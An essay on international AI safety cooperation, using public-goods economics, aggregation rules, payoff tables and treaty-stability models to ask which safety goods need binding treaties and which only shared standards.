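# Which AI safety goods need a binding international treaty, and which need only shared standards

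## Global public goods and the kinds of international agreement

Governments that want to cooperate on AI safety can negotiate a treaty, which creates obligations under international law, or adopt a shared standard, which is a common method, format or minimum that no treaty obliges them to keep. A government, or a public institute that tests AI models for it, will usually want more than its diplomats can negotiate. It may want more safety research, common tests, accident reports, safeguards against misuse, and perhaps a limit on how capable models may become. It has to decide which of these justify years of treaty negotiation and which would work as well, or better, as standards.

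UN bodies have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. On 21 November 2026, in Geneva, the 128 members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work towards an accord by 2028. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention's consensus rule lets a single country block a proposal. An accord in 2028 would come fifteen years after discussions began, and according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), it could still be optional.

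Twelve days before the Geneva decision, the French presidency announced a joint text on AI security. Several governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed the text and supported independent evaluations and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The two episodes are not directly comparable, because weapons are a harder subject than model testing. But a text without obligations is clearly easier to produce. When such a text is good enough depends on what governments want to supply and whether each has its own reasons to do its part.

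### Public goods and club goods

In economics, a public good has two properties. It is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that the supplier cannot keep anyone from benefiting, or could do so only at very high cost. The classic example is the lighthouse, which also appears in a 2009 review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* Its light warns every ship, and one ship's use of it does not reduce its value to others. A global public good, such as the eradication of smallpox, has the same two properties and benefits people in all countries.

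An example from AI is a published method for testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Any developer can use the method without leaving less of it for others, and once it is public nobody can withdraw it. If testing keeps a dangerous model off the market, even people who have never heard of the test benefit.

Now suppose the inventors share the method only with laboratories that sign an access agreement. Many can still use it at once, but its owners can withhold it from non-members, and this makes it a club good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, set out the full scheme, with examples for each kind:

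| | Owners can keep others out | Nobody can keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **Use leaves as much as before** | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals | Public good: a stable climate |

Whether a good in the bottom row is a public good or a club good is often a matter of choice. The economist William Nordhaus counts GPS signals as a public good, while the table lists satellite networks as a club good. Both are right, because an operator can leave its signal open to everyone or scramble it and sell access. Much of AI safety involves a similar choice. Blomquist and colleagues observe that countries may prefer to keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, even where sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. They also distinguish the tools from their purpose. A government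 can withhold a testing method, but it cannot exclude other countries from the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

### Free riding, and why states are worse at curing it

Free riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. In an invented example, ten countries can each spend $100 million on safety research, and each $100 million lowers risk by an amount worth $30 million to every one of the ten. If all ten pay, each receives $300 million in benefits, a net gain of $200 million. If one country stays out while the other nine pay, it receives $270 million in benefits and spends nothing. Each country is better off staying out whatever the others do, because its own $100 million brings it only $30 million in benefits. If all ten governments act on that, none of the research happens.

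An AI company also pays the full cost of its safety measures, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

Within a country, a government can, at least in principle, solve the free-riding problem by taxing everyone to pay for the lighthouse. No government can do this across countries. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Nordhaus calls this the Westphalian dilemma, after the peace of 1648 from which the system of sovereign states grew. Under international law, a state takes on an obligation only if it consents, so even a very large majority of countries cannot legally force the rest to contribute.

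Barrett adds in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no state has to join a treaty, that a member can give notice and leave, and that no outside authority can reliably force a member to comply. So a treaty that requires real sacrifice has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it as long as the others do.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty under which rich countries accepted limits on their emissions, is the standard cautionary example. As first designed, it would have covered 63% of the world's 1990 emissions. The United States withdrew in 2001, no middle-income or developing country took on a limit, and by 2012 the protocol covered barely a fifth of world emissions. Nordhaus attributes the failure largely to free riding.

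AI differs from climate in two ways, one that makes cooperation easier and one that makes it harder. Only a few countries host the most capable developers, and small groups find it easier to cooperate. David Hume remarked in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, while a thousand will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. But a country that neglects AI safety may get ahead of its rivals as well as save money, whereas a ship that does not pay for the lighthouse only saves money. Blomquist and colleagues note that governments hesitate to spend on safety when they fear that rivals will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage. A scheme that only shares the cost of safety would not address that fear.

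### Binding, enforceable, followed

People who call for "binding rules" on AI often mean rules that countries will keep, but countries can break rules that legally bind them.

An agreement is binding if it creates obligations under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce them. It is enforceable if a breach is likely to be detected and to leave the violator worse off. It is widely followed if most of those it concerns comply, for whatever reason. News reports mix these up. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that the Geneva text leaves open whether the 2028 measures will be "legally enforceable". Delegates actually left open whether the measures will be binding, which is a separate question from whether they could be enforced.

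The Kyoto Protocol was legally binding but could not be effectively enforced, and countries faced no penalty for staying out or leaving. Barrett complained in 1999, before the treaty had entered into force, that its negotiators had focused on emission limits and given little thought to participation and enforcement. AI treaties raise the same concerns. In September 2024, countries including the United States and the United Kingdom signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the law firm RPC describes as the first legally binding treaty on the subject. A state takes on the convention's duties only when it ratifies, and ratification does not itself settle what consequences a breach would bring.

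Rules can also be enforceable without binding any state. If a large economy admits only AI products that have passed a certain test, a foreign developer that skips the test loses that market, even if its own government has not signed any agreement.

There are also rules that almost everyone follows although no treaty requires them and nobody punishes a breach, such as the technical protocols of the internet. A network that used its own protocol could not exchange traffic with the rest, which is reason enough to conform.

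States mostly comply with the treaties they join, but this is limited evidence that the treaties work. Barrett offers two possible explanations for the compliance. States may want to avoid a reputation for breaking their word, or they may sign only what they would have been happy to do anyway. He also describes treaties that every affected country joins and obeys but that still fail because the members agreed to do too little. In these cases, countries free ride by negotiating weak obligations rather than by staying out of the treaty or breaking it.

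The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, successfully combined all three. But even there, the negotiators had left the compliance clauses unspecified, and enforcement came from outside them. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties signalled that they would restrict trade, and their threat worked. Whether an AI agreement is enforceable therefore depends on who would notice a breach and whether they would be willing to respond, more than on the agreement's wording.

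### How AI safety became a "global public good"

The description of AI safety as a global public good is fairly new. Chinese researchers released a report called *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Some famous scientists then endorsed the description at the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists, in Venice on 6–8 September 2024. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

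In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories wrote that the global nature of the risks makes it necessary "to recognize AI safety as a global public good". They asked states to consider three processes:

- **Emergency preparedness.** National safety authorities would meet through an international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents, and preparing tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response) and contingency plans.
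- **Safety assurance.** Before deploying a model above certain capability thresholds, developers would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe.
- **Independent research.** Global funds would pay for work on safety and on verification, the techniques with which one state could check what a developer or another state claims.

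For the longer term they wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose catastrophic risks to the world.

In the version of the statement that Gardels reproduced in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the research funds should eventually amount to a third of AI research and development; the archived copy has only "a significant fraction". Either amount would be large enough to make free riding a practical problem, and the signatories offered no formula for dividing the cost.

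One argument for treating AI safety as a global public good is that a disaster would not stop at borders, so everyone has a stake in preventing it. This is correct, but it only establishes that nobody can be excluded from the benefit. It doesn't settle who should act or under what kind of agreement.

In a paper of 11 March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues ask whether it is useful to treat AI safety as a global public good, without recommending policies. The sixteen authors came from Oxford, Tsinghua University, the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI, among other places. The case in favour is that markets and single governments will supply too little safety, which justifies public money and coordination in terms that appeal to national interest. The framing also directs negotiators to institutions and funding arrangements they can copy from climate and public health. It also allows for great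 powers acting alone. Following the economist Mancur Olson, the paper describes a "privileged group" of states with so much at stake that they will supply a public good whatever others do, for instance by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve themselves. It adds that great powers deciding separately could still contribute to a race.

But they worry that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute responsibility by spreading it over everybody. At present it is natural to hold the leading developers, and the states that host them, responsible for making AI safe. They suggest building up from national and regional rules, as nuclear and aviation safety did, so that it stays clear who has to do what at each level.

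The worry seems justified as a point about rhetoric, since a company that wants to avoid regulation at home could well start calling for global solutions. But it does not follow from the economics, because the definition of a public good specifies who benefits and leaves open who should provide it. Every ship can use a lighthouse that a single keeper runs. Climate negotiators combined a shared good with unequal duties under the formula "common but differentiated responsibilities". This had a drawback, since emissions then grew faster in the countries that Kyoto did not limit, but the duties were at least assigned in writing to named countries.

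### Five components instead of one

A bigger problem with the phrase is that "AI safety" covers too many different acts to classify as one kind of good. For example, a laboratory publishes a test, a government reports an accident, a company blocks a user, and two rivals refrain from building something. These acts differ in who has to perform them, who would gain by cheating, and whether anyone could detect the cheating. The Venice signatories put several of them under a single heading, although a common format for incident reports and a ban on certain models are very different diplomatic projects.

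According to *On financing global and international public goods*, the institutions that a public good needs depend on whether it is non-rival, whether people can be excluded from it, and how individual contributions combine into the total supply. Blomquist and colleagues point out that it is a waste of time to concentrate on individual firms when a component of safety requires international coordination, or to negotiate an international agreement on a component that organisations can manage by themselves.

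So the classification has to start with the individual components of AI safety that countries can supply or neglect, which one might call safety goods. Five of these goods cover most of what governments discuss.

- **Safety research:** finding out how to build AI systems that people can control, and how to check that somebody else has done so.
- **Evaluation standards:** common methods for testing what a model can do and how it behaves, so that a result from one country means something in another.
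- **Incident sharing:** telling other governments and developers when a system has caused harm or come close to it.
- **Misuse controls:** safeguards that stop people from using a model for purposes such as cyberattacks or building weapons.
- **Limits on development:** restraint in how fast, or on what scale, developers build more capable models.

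## How contributions combine, and what that does to incentives

Countries have different reasons to neglect each of these five goods, depending largely on how their contributions combine. If one laboratory publishes a working method for controlling AI systems, everyone else can use it, however little they did to find it. But if every developer except one protects its models against theft, thieves will target the unprotected one, and the others' precautions will achieve little. Economists use the term aggregation rule, or aggregation technology, for the way individual contributions combine into the total supply of a good. A negotiator who knows the rule can use simple arithmetic to work out whether a country would contribute alone, contribute only if it trusted the others to do so, or stay out whatever they did.

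### From one rule to five

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. If x₁ is the first country's contribution, x₂ the second's, and so on up to xₙ, the total supply is

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described two other possibilities. One of his examples was a dike around a circular island. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so extra height anywhere else makes nobody safer. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, gave the formula for this case as the smallest contribution:

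X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A good that follows this rule is a weakest-link good. At the other extreme is the search for a cure, where the best research team makes the breakthrough for everyone and the other teams' work turns out to be redundant. Supply then equals the largest contribution:

X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

This is a single-best-effort good, which Hirshleifer called best-shot. The ordinary case, in which supply is the sum, is an aggregate-effort good.

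Starting in the 1990s, Todd Sandler and several co-authors applied these rules to international problems such as disease control and peacekeeping. They thought the pure minimum and pure maximum were rare in practice, and analyzed the cases in between.

Barrett brought the idea to a wider audience. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he treated the aggregation rule as one of four features that make a good easy or hard to supply. The others were how many countries share the good, whether they can supply part of it or only all of it, and what each country stands to gain and give up. His *Why Cooperate?* (2007) gave each of the three rules its own chapter and added two types of good. Countries supply a mutual-restraint good by refraining from something each would gain by doing, such as testing nuclear weapons. They supply a coordination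 good by all doing the same thing, such as measuring time in the same way. These two types describe what a country has to do, without adding a new formula. What a country has to do affects which kind of agreement works.

### One example, five ways

Suppose three identical countries each decide whether to contribute to a safety good. Contributing costs 4, and full supply is worth 9 to each country. They decide at the same time and cannot make enforceable promises. Each country compares its payoff from contributing with its payoff from not contributing, and both may depend on how many of the other two contribute.

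The table gives one country's net payoff. The three numbers in each cell are for the cases where none, one or both of the other two countries do their part.

| Type of good | This country does its part | This country does not |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | −1, 2, 5 | 0, 3, 6 |
| Weakest link | −4, −4, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single best effort | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 9, 9 |
| Mutual restraint | −6, −3, 0 | −5, −2, 1 |
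| Coordination | −1, 2, 5 | 3, 3, 3 |

With **aggregate effort**, each contribution is worth 3 to every country. If both other countries contribute, a country that joins them gets 9 − 4 = 5, while one that stays out gets 6. If only one other contributes, joining gives 2 and staying out gives 3. If neither does, joining gives −1 and staying out gives 0. Staying out is always better by 1, so nobody contributes and everybody gets 0, although all three could have had 5. Barrett's main example is climate change, where every country's emissions count towards the same total.

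A **weakest-link** good is worth 9 to each country if all three contribute, and nothing otherwise. If both others contribute, a country gets a net 5 by joining them and 0 by staying out, so it joins. If either of the others stays out, the country would lose 4 by contributing, so it stays out too. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which all contribute and one in which none does, and no country can gain by cheating on the first.

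But a country has to decide before it knows what the others will do. Contributing is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance that both others will contribute is above 4/9. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to be more than two-thirds sure of each.

**Single best effort.** One contribution is enough to give all three countries 9. If nobody else contributes, a country gets 5 by contributing and 0 by staying out, so it contributes. If somebody else already has, it gets 5 by contributing and 9 by staying out. If countries act predictably, the only stable outcome is that exactly one contributes, and each would prefer that another country did. The good is likely to appear, but a quarrel over who contributes can delay it. If each country instead decides at random, contributing with probability 1/3, none can do better by changing its behaviour, but nobody contributes in 8 cases out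 of 27.

A country acts alone only if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. If the good cost 12 instead of 4, no country would buy it alone for a benefit of 9, but the three could each contribute 4 and get a total benefit of 27. A 1953 cost-sharing treaty created CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which Barrett's 2006 chapter cites as a project that probably would not have been worthwhile for any one country alone. If a project needs every share, each country faces the same choice as in the weakest-link game. A country that pays 4 gets 9 if the other two also pay, and loses its 4 if they do not. So a breakthrough that benefits everyone may still require an agreement if it is expensive enough.

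**Mutual restraint.** Each country can hold back, which is its contribution, or break out, which gains it 4 but harms every country, itself included, by 3. If both others hold back, a country gets 0 by doing the same and 4 − 3 = 1 by breaking out. If both others break out, it gets −6 by holding back and −5 by joining them. Breaking out is better by 1 whatever the others do, so all three break out and each gets −5 instead of the 0 they would get if they all held back.

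These payoffs are those of the aggregate-effort game with 5 subtracted from each, so the temptation is the same. The practical problem differs because restraint creates no bill for rich and poor countries to divide. There is also nothing to inspect when everyone complies, so the other parties have to satisfy themselves that something has not happened.

The result depends on how bad each country thinks the harm is. If a government believes that each breakout lowers every country's payoff by 1 instead of 3, it expects a payoff of 4 − 3 = 1 when all three countries break out, which is better than the 0 it gets from universal restraint. Such a government has no reason to want the agreement. Jonathan Anomaly raised a related objection in his review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, which counted international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly replied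 that it is unclear how many people have any opinion on these subjects, let alone want a ban. He asked readers to distinguish what people collectively want from what some moral theory says they should want.

**Coordination.** Suppose each of three countries has its own test standard, and a standard is worth 3 to each user for every country using it, so a national standard is worth 3. Switching to a common standard subtracts 4 from a country's payoff. If both other countries have switched, the third gets 9 − 4 = 5 by switching and 3 by keeping its own standard. If only one other has switched, a country gets 2 by switching and 3 by staying. If neither has, it gets −1 by switching and 3 by staying. No country gains by switching first or second, but once two have switched, the third will follow.

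No country wants to leave afterwards either, because it has already put in the 4 and would drop from 9 to 3 by going back to its national standard. If one did leave, the other two would keep the common standard, which would still give them 6 each. A weakest-link good lacks this resilience, because after one departure the other two put in 4 and get nothing in return.

### Which agreement suits which good

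Barrett's book includes a table of practical conclusions he drew from the five types. Its main entries are below, as reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI.

| Type and examples | What countries need to agree on | Is enforcement hard? | Usual instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort: asteroid defence, knowledge | In many cases, what to do and who pays | Not normally | Treaties in some cases, international organisations in others |
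| Weakest link: disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Minimum standards for everyone | Yes, except when supply requires only coordination | Consensus decisions, UN Security Council resolutions, customary law |
| Aggregate effort: climate, ozone layer | Who does how much | Yes | Treaties |
| Mutual restraint: non-use of nuclear weapons, test bans | What nobody may do | Yes | Treaties, norms, customary law |
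| Coordination: standards for time, oil tankers, cars | Which standard to use | No, but enough countries have to take part | Non-binding resolutions, treaties in some cases |

(Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states have long followed them in the belief that they are law.)

The enforcement column is a better guide to which goods need a treaty than whether countries have something to agree on, since they usually do in every row. How hard enforcement is follows fairly directly from the payoffs. It is hard where a country gains by dropping out while the others carry on, as with aggregate effort and mutual restraint, and easier in the coordination game, where a country that drops out leaves itself worse off.

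For weakest-link goods, Barrett lists enforcement as hard, except where supply requires only coordination. In the example, the rules don't need penalties, although people often assume they must have them whenever one careless country can ruin things for everybody. A country that believes the others will contribute wants to contribute as well, since dropping out would leave it 5 worse off. It needs good reason to believe that they will, which might come from published plans, inspections or a date on which all three start together.

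Penalties become necessary when a country would neglect its part even if it were certain that the others would do theirs. Barrett lists the reflagging of ships among his weakest-link examples. A state with lax rules can attract shipowners avoiding stricter ones and collect registration fees, so it may do best when every other state is careful. Negotiators dealing with a weakest-link good should therefore ask whether any country would still gain by neglecting its part if all the others did theirs. If none would, a shared standard may be enough, along with some way to assure each country that the others will comply.

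Some countries may be unable to pay. Suppose the third country in the weakest-link example has no money. Either of the other two could pay the third country's 4 as well as its own and still gain 9 − 8 = 1. But it would gain 5 if the other one paid the third country's share instead. The two therefore disagree over who should help, as in the single-best-effort game. Anomaly criticized Barrett for ignoring this problem, arguing that rich countries have an interest in strengthening the weak links but an equal interest in letting other rich countries do it.

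An ordinary treaty also suits weakest-link goods poorly, because the good may need every country to take part and no country has to join. In his 2006 chapter, Barrett considers treaties helpful for goods where countries' contributions add up, such as climate protection, but possibly inappropriate where participation has to be universal. The World Health Organization partly avoids this problem, because regulations its assembly adopts bind every member state that does not explicitly reject them. Participation is still voluntary, but a government that does nothing is bound, whereas under an ordinary treaty it would not be.

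Negotiators can sometimes move a problem from one category to another. A climate treaty that limits emissions depends on aggregate effort, so it needs strong enforcement. Barrett suggests an agreement on technologies instead. If a new technology becomes more attractive as more countries adopt it, then once enough have done so, the rest will want to adopt it without being forced. This works only if the technology really has that property, which negotiators cannot create by writing it into the treaty.

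### When nobody gains by cheating and cooperation still fails

In theory, then, weakest-link goods look fairly easy to provide, because everyone contributing is stable and the best outcome for everybody. But people may not all contribute, since each of them loses by contributing if someone else doesn't. The classic test is van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. The details below come from Crawford (1991), *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*.

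Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University played the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each point of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each point of their own effort. After each round, the players learned only the group's lowest effort.

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Dropping to 6 while all the others stayed at 7 would have cut a player's earnings from $1.30 to $1.20, so there was nothing to gain by cheating. Anyone could see from the payoff table that 7 was the best choice for the group and for each person in it, provided that the others chose it too.

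Players' first-round choices varied widely, but effort then fell toward the lowest level, 1. Within ten rounds, 72% of the players had reached that level, and it was the most common choice in the last round of every session.

The experimenters then set the cost of effort to zero for some of the groups, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. In these groups, 84% chose 7 in the first round and 96% chose it by the fifth, so the students evidently understood the game. But when the experimenters restored the cost, cooperation collapsed again, even though nearly everyone had just cooperated. The collapse was faster than before, with 84% at the lowest effort within five rounds.

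Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players don't know what the others will do even when everyone knows the rules and payoffs. The number of players matters a great deal. In the three-country example, a country had to be two-thirds sure of each of the other two. With fourteen others and the same cost and benefit, it would have to be about 94% sure of each. In the laboratory, groups of two behaved very differently from larger ones. When the same two people stayed together, 90% of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, choices drifted with no clear trend.

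Later experiments are more encouraging than these results, which on their own suggest that large weakest-link agreements will fail even where nobody is tempted to cheat. *When and Why?*, a 2006 review by Devetag and Ortmann, reports that several teams reproduced the collapse in groups of 6 to 14, but that there were many ways to prevent it. Cooperation became more common when players could announce their intentions beforehand, even though the announcements were free and non-binding. It also held up when experimenters started with a small group that had learned to cooperate and added members slowly, telling the newcomers about the group's record. Lowering the cost of effort helped too, as did playing more rounds with less at stake in each. Devetag and Ortmann concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory.

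The order of play also seems to matter, perhaps because someone who moves second has less to guess about. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, players who took turns behaved much as theory predicts, free riding least on weakest-link goods and most on single-best-effort goods.

Governments resemble the later experiments more than the original one. They talk to each other constantly, they deal with the same partners for decades, and for some problems only a handful of them matter. This gives some reason to expect that a modest agreement, with announcements and a bit of monitoring, could get a weakest-link good supplied. But Devetag and Ortmann say that reviewing experiments can hardly settle how common coordination failure is. The stakes also differ, since a student who trusted the wrong people lost about a dollar, while a government that fears for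 its security if it misjudges a rival will want much more than two-thirds certainty, which talk alone may not provide.

### Most real goods lie in between

Few goods fit the minimum or the maximum exactly. On Hirshleifer's island, if the ground is uneven, raising a stretch of the dike that isn't the lowest may still help a little. In the search for a cure, the runner-up may also produce something useful. The world benefited from having two good polio vaccines, Salk's and Sabin's. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, therefore prefer two softer categories. The smallest contribution has the largest effect on the total for a weaker-link good, and the largest contribution does for a better-shot good, but in both cases the other contributions still add something.

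Hirshleifer's 1985 correction contains a formula that covers the ground between the minimum and the sum. Rank the contributions from smallest (x₁) to largest (xₙ) and give each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the total level of a safety good is a weighted sum of countries' contributions, ranked from smallest to largest. If every weight is 1, the total is the ordinary sum. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, only the smallest contribution counts, which makes it a weakest-link good. Falling weights between these extremes give a weaker-link good. For instance, if three countries contribute 1, 2 and 3 units, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the total is 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75. An extra unit from the least careful country raises the total by 1, while an extra unit from the most careful raises it by only 0.25. Money for improvement should therefore go to the least careful country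 first, but extra effort by the most careful country still helps, which it would not for a weakest-link good.

The softer, "weaker-link" version can bring back the temptation to cheat. Arce and Sandler give an example in which two countries can each supply 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If both supply 2, each nets 4. But full cooperation is not stable, because a country that cut back to 1 unit would save 2, lose only 1.5 in benefits, and so net 4.5. In the stable outcomes, one country supplies a single unit and nets 1, while the other supplies nothing and nets 3. In a second example, the benefits of extra supply fall off more slowly, and full cooperation is stable, as it would be for a strict weakest-link good. To tell whether an agreement on a weaker-link good needs enforcement, one therefore has to estimate how much a country would lose by doing a little less than its partners.

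Arce and Sandler also suggest a way to improve the outcome without an enforcer. An institution picks one of three plans at random and tells each country only its own contribution. In two of the plans, one country gives 2 units and the other gives 1; in the third, both give 2. A country told to give 2 therefore does not know whether its partner was told to give 1 or 2. If both obey, each can expect a payoff of 3.67 on average, against at most 3 in the stable outcomes without signals. Drivers at a crossroads similarly obey a rule about who goes first without knowing in advance whom it will favour, and allies can agree that whoever is closest to a crisis will send most of the peacekeepers before they know where the crisis will be. With these particular payoffs, however, a country told to give 2 units can expect 3.25 whether it obeys, gives 1 unit or gives nothing, so even a slight extra gain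 from cheating would break the arrangement.

Better-shot goods depend less on every country contributing. In the corresponding example with two countries, one stable outcome has one country supplying 2 units and the other 1, with payoffs of 5 and 7. If the smaller contributor gave nothing, the payoffs would be 3 and 7. When Arce and Sandler add a third country, the combined payoff is highest when two countries contribute fully and the third contributes nothing, and it falls if all three contribute. A small group of willing countries can therefore supply this kind of good for the whole world, and there is little point in their waiting for universal membership. Arce and Sandler do not recommend such subgroups for weaker-link goods, because the countries left out may be the ones whose efforts matter most.

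### The type depends on how the good is divided

Arce and Sandler classify promoting nuclear non-proliferation as a better-shot good, while Barrett's table lists non-proliferation under mutual restraint. Both classifications are defensible because they concern different acts. One powerful country can do a lot to discourage others from building a bomb, by pressuring them or offering protection, and a second country's efforts add something to the first's. But non-proliferation also requires many countries to each decide not to build one. Arce and Sandler similarly treat verifying a treaty as better-shot, because good monitoring by one country serves all the others, but enforcing it as weaker-link, because smugglers look for the border with the fewest controls.

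The 2016 AI Impacts article was an early attempt to apply Barrett's scheme to AI. It was about how the world could get artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly surpasses human cognitive abilities, that is safe and benefits humanity. It divided this aim into components and put two of them in different rows of the table.

One component was the technical problem of giving such a system the right values and keeping it under control. AI Impacts classed this, taken in isolation, as a single-best-effort good similar to asteroid defence. A solution found by one country would work for all, and it may well be in some country's interest to find it alone. The other component was ensuring that no government captured the benefits of superintelligence for its own country or political allies. This was a mutual-restraint good, since each government would be tempted to capture those benefits and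 would expect its rivals to do the same.

If governments fear that whoever develops advanced AI first will keep the benefits, they have a reason to race, and a country in a race may put speed before safety. AI Impacts therefore expected a serious effort on the technical problems only if there were no race. By the payoffs above, safety research should need little more than an understanding about who pays, but in this account it also depends on restraint, which is much harder to arrange. The possible answers in the article included an enforceable treaty and a taboo like the one on nuclear weapons, which no country has used since 1945, even in wars where they would have brought a military advantage.

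The article assumed that governments would lead the development of superintelligence, and acknowledged that this was not the case in 2016. If companies lead instead, a government can keep a promise of restraint only if it is able to restrain its companies. The technical component can also be divided into finding a method for controlling a superintelligent system and getting developers to use it. One successful laboratory may be enough to find the method, but the world's safety then depends on every developer capable of building such a system using that method, including the most careless.

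## When a binding treaty does more than a shared standard

A government can lawfully free ride on a treaty by declining to join or by leaving. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* reports that Canada withdrew from several environmental agreements in 2013, including the UN Convention to Combat Desertification.

Staying in a treaty and ignoring it can be almost as easy as leaving. Under Kyoto, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. In 2005 they were about 30% above that target, and its government later gave up on meeting it (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). The parties had agreed that, as a penalty, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the limits for that period needed each country's consent, so a violator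 could withhold its consent until its limit was high enough to offset the penalty.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers a contrast. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and WTO panels ruled against them. The European Union then prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state fiercely contested in the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. Both agreements were binding, but in the trade dispute the injured party controlled the penalty, which would have hit only the country that broke the rules.

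According to Barrett, an effective climate treaty has to attract enough countries, get them to comply, and require enough of them to make a difference. Negotiators who meet one of these requirements often make another harder to meet. When the United States announced that it would not ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon "sinks", such as forests, before they would ratify. They got the credit and stayed in, but the treaty achieved less as a result.

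### How much a self-enforcing treaty can achieve

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds that when many countries share a resource, agreements that no outsider can enforce do little better than no agreement at all. A model in *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) shows why.

Each country i chooses a contribution xᵢ. It benefits from the total, X, and its costs rise with the square of its own contribution. With the constants set to their simplest values, its payoff is

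uᵢ = X − xᵢ²/2

A country acting alone contributes 1 unit, because any more would lower its own payoff. If m countries form a treaty and maximise their joint payoff, each counts the benefit to all m members and so contributes m units.

Suppose there are ten countries. Without a treaty, each contributes 1 and gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If all ten join, each contributes 10 and gets 100 − 50 = 50. But if one leaves, the other nine contribute 9 each and the leaver contributes 1. The leaver then gets 82 − 0.5 = 81.5, more than the 50 it would get by staying. The table shows the same comparison for smaller treaties.

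| Members of the treaty | Payoff to a member | Payoff to that member if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |

Countries keep leaving until three remain, when each member is just willing to stay. Total contributions are then 16, compared with 10 without a treaty and 100 with full cooperation. With a hundred countries, the treaty would still have three members and would raise total contributions from 100 to 106, compared with 10,000 under full cooperation.

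The number three depends on assuming that every country values the good equally, benefits rise in proportion to the total, and costs follow that particular curve. It also assumes that countries don't pay each other and that membership doesn't affect anything else, such as trade. Harstad notes that other cost and benefit curves can give quite different numbers, and that some real coalitions are much larger than the model predicts. The total number of countries matters too. If only three countries could supply the good, a treaty among all three would be full cooperation, and it would be stable. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, which has few leading countries.

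The model also assumes that the remaining members respond to a departure only by doing what then suits them best. In the ten-country case they cut their contributions from 10 to 9, which is hardly a punishment. If they threatened to stop cooperating altogether, leaving would look much less attractive. Harstad works out when such a threat would be enough to stop a member from secretly contributing what it would outside the treaty. With the contributions used above, the member complies if

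q ≥ 1/δ − 1

where q is the probability that the others detect the breach, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. A patient government, with δ at 0.9, complies if the others have at least an 11% chance of catching it. At 0.6 they need a 67% chance. Below 0.5 even certain detection is not enough. An AI agreement would therefore be fragile if a government thought that one successful breach could put it permanently ahead, since it would then care little about losing its partners' cooperation afterwards.

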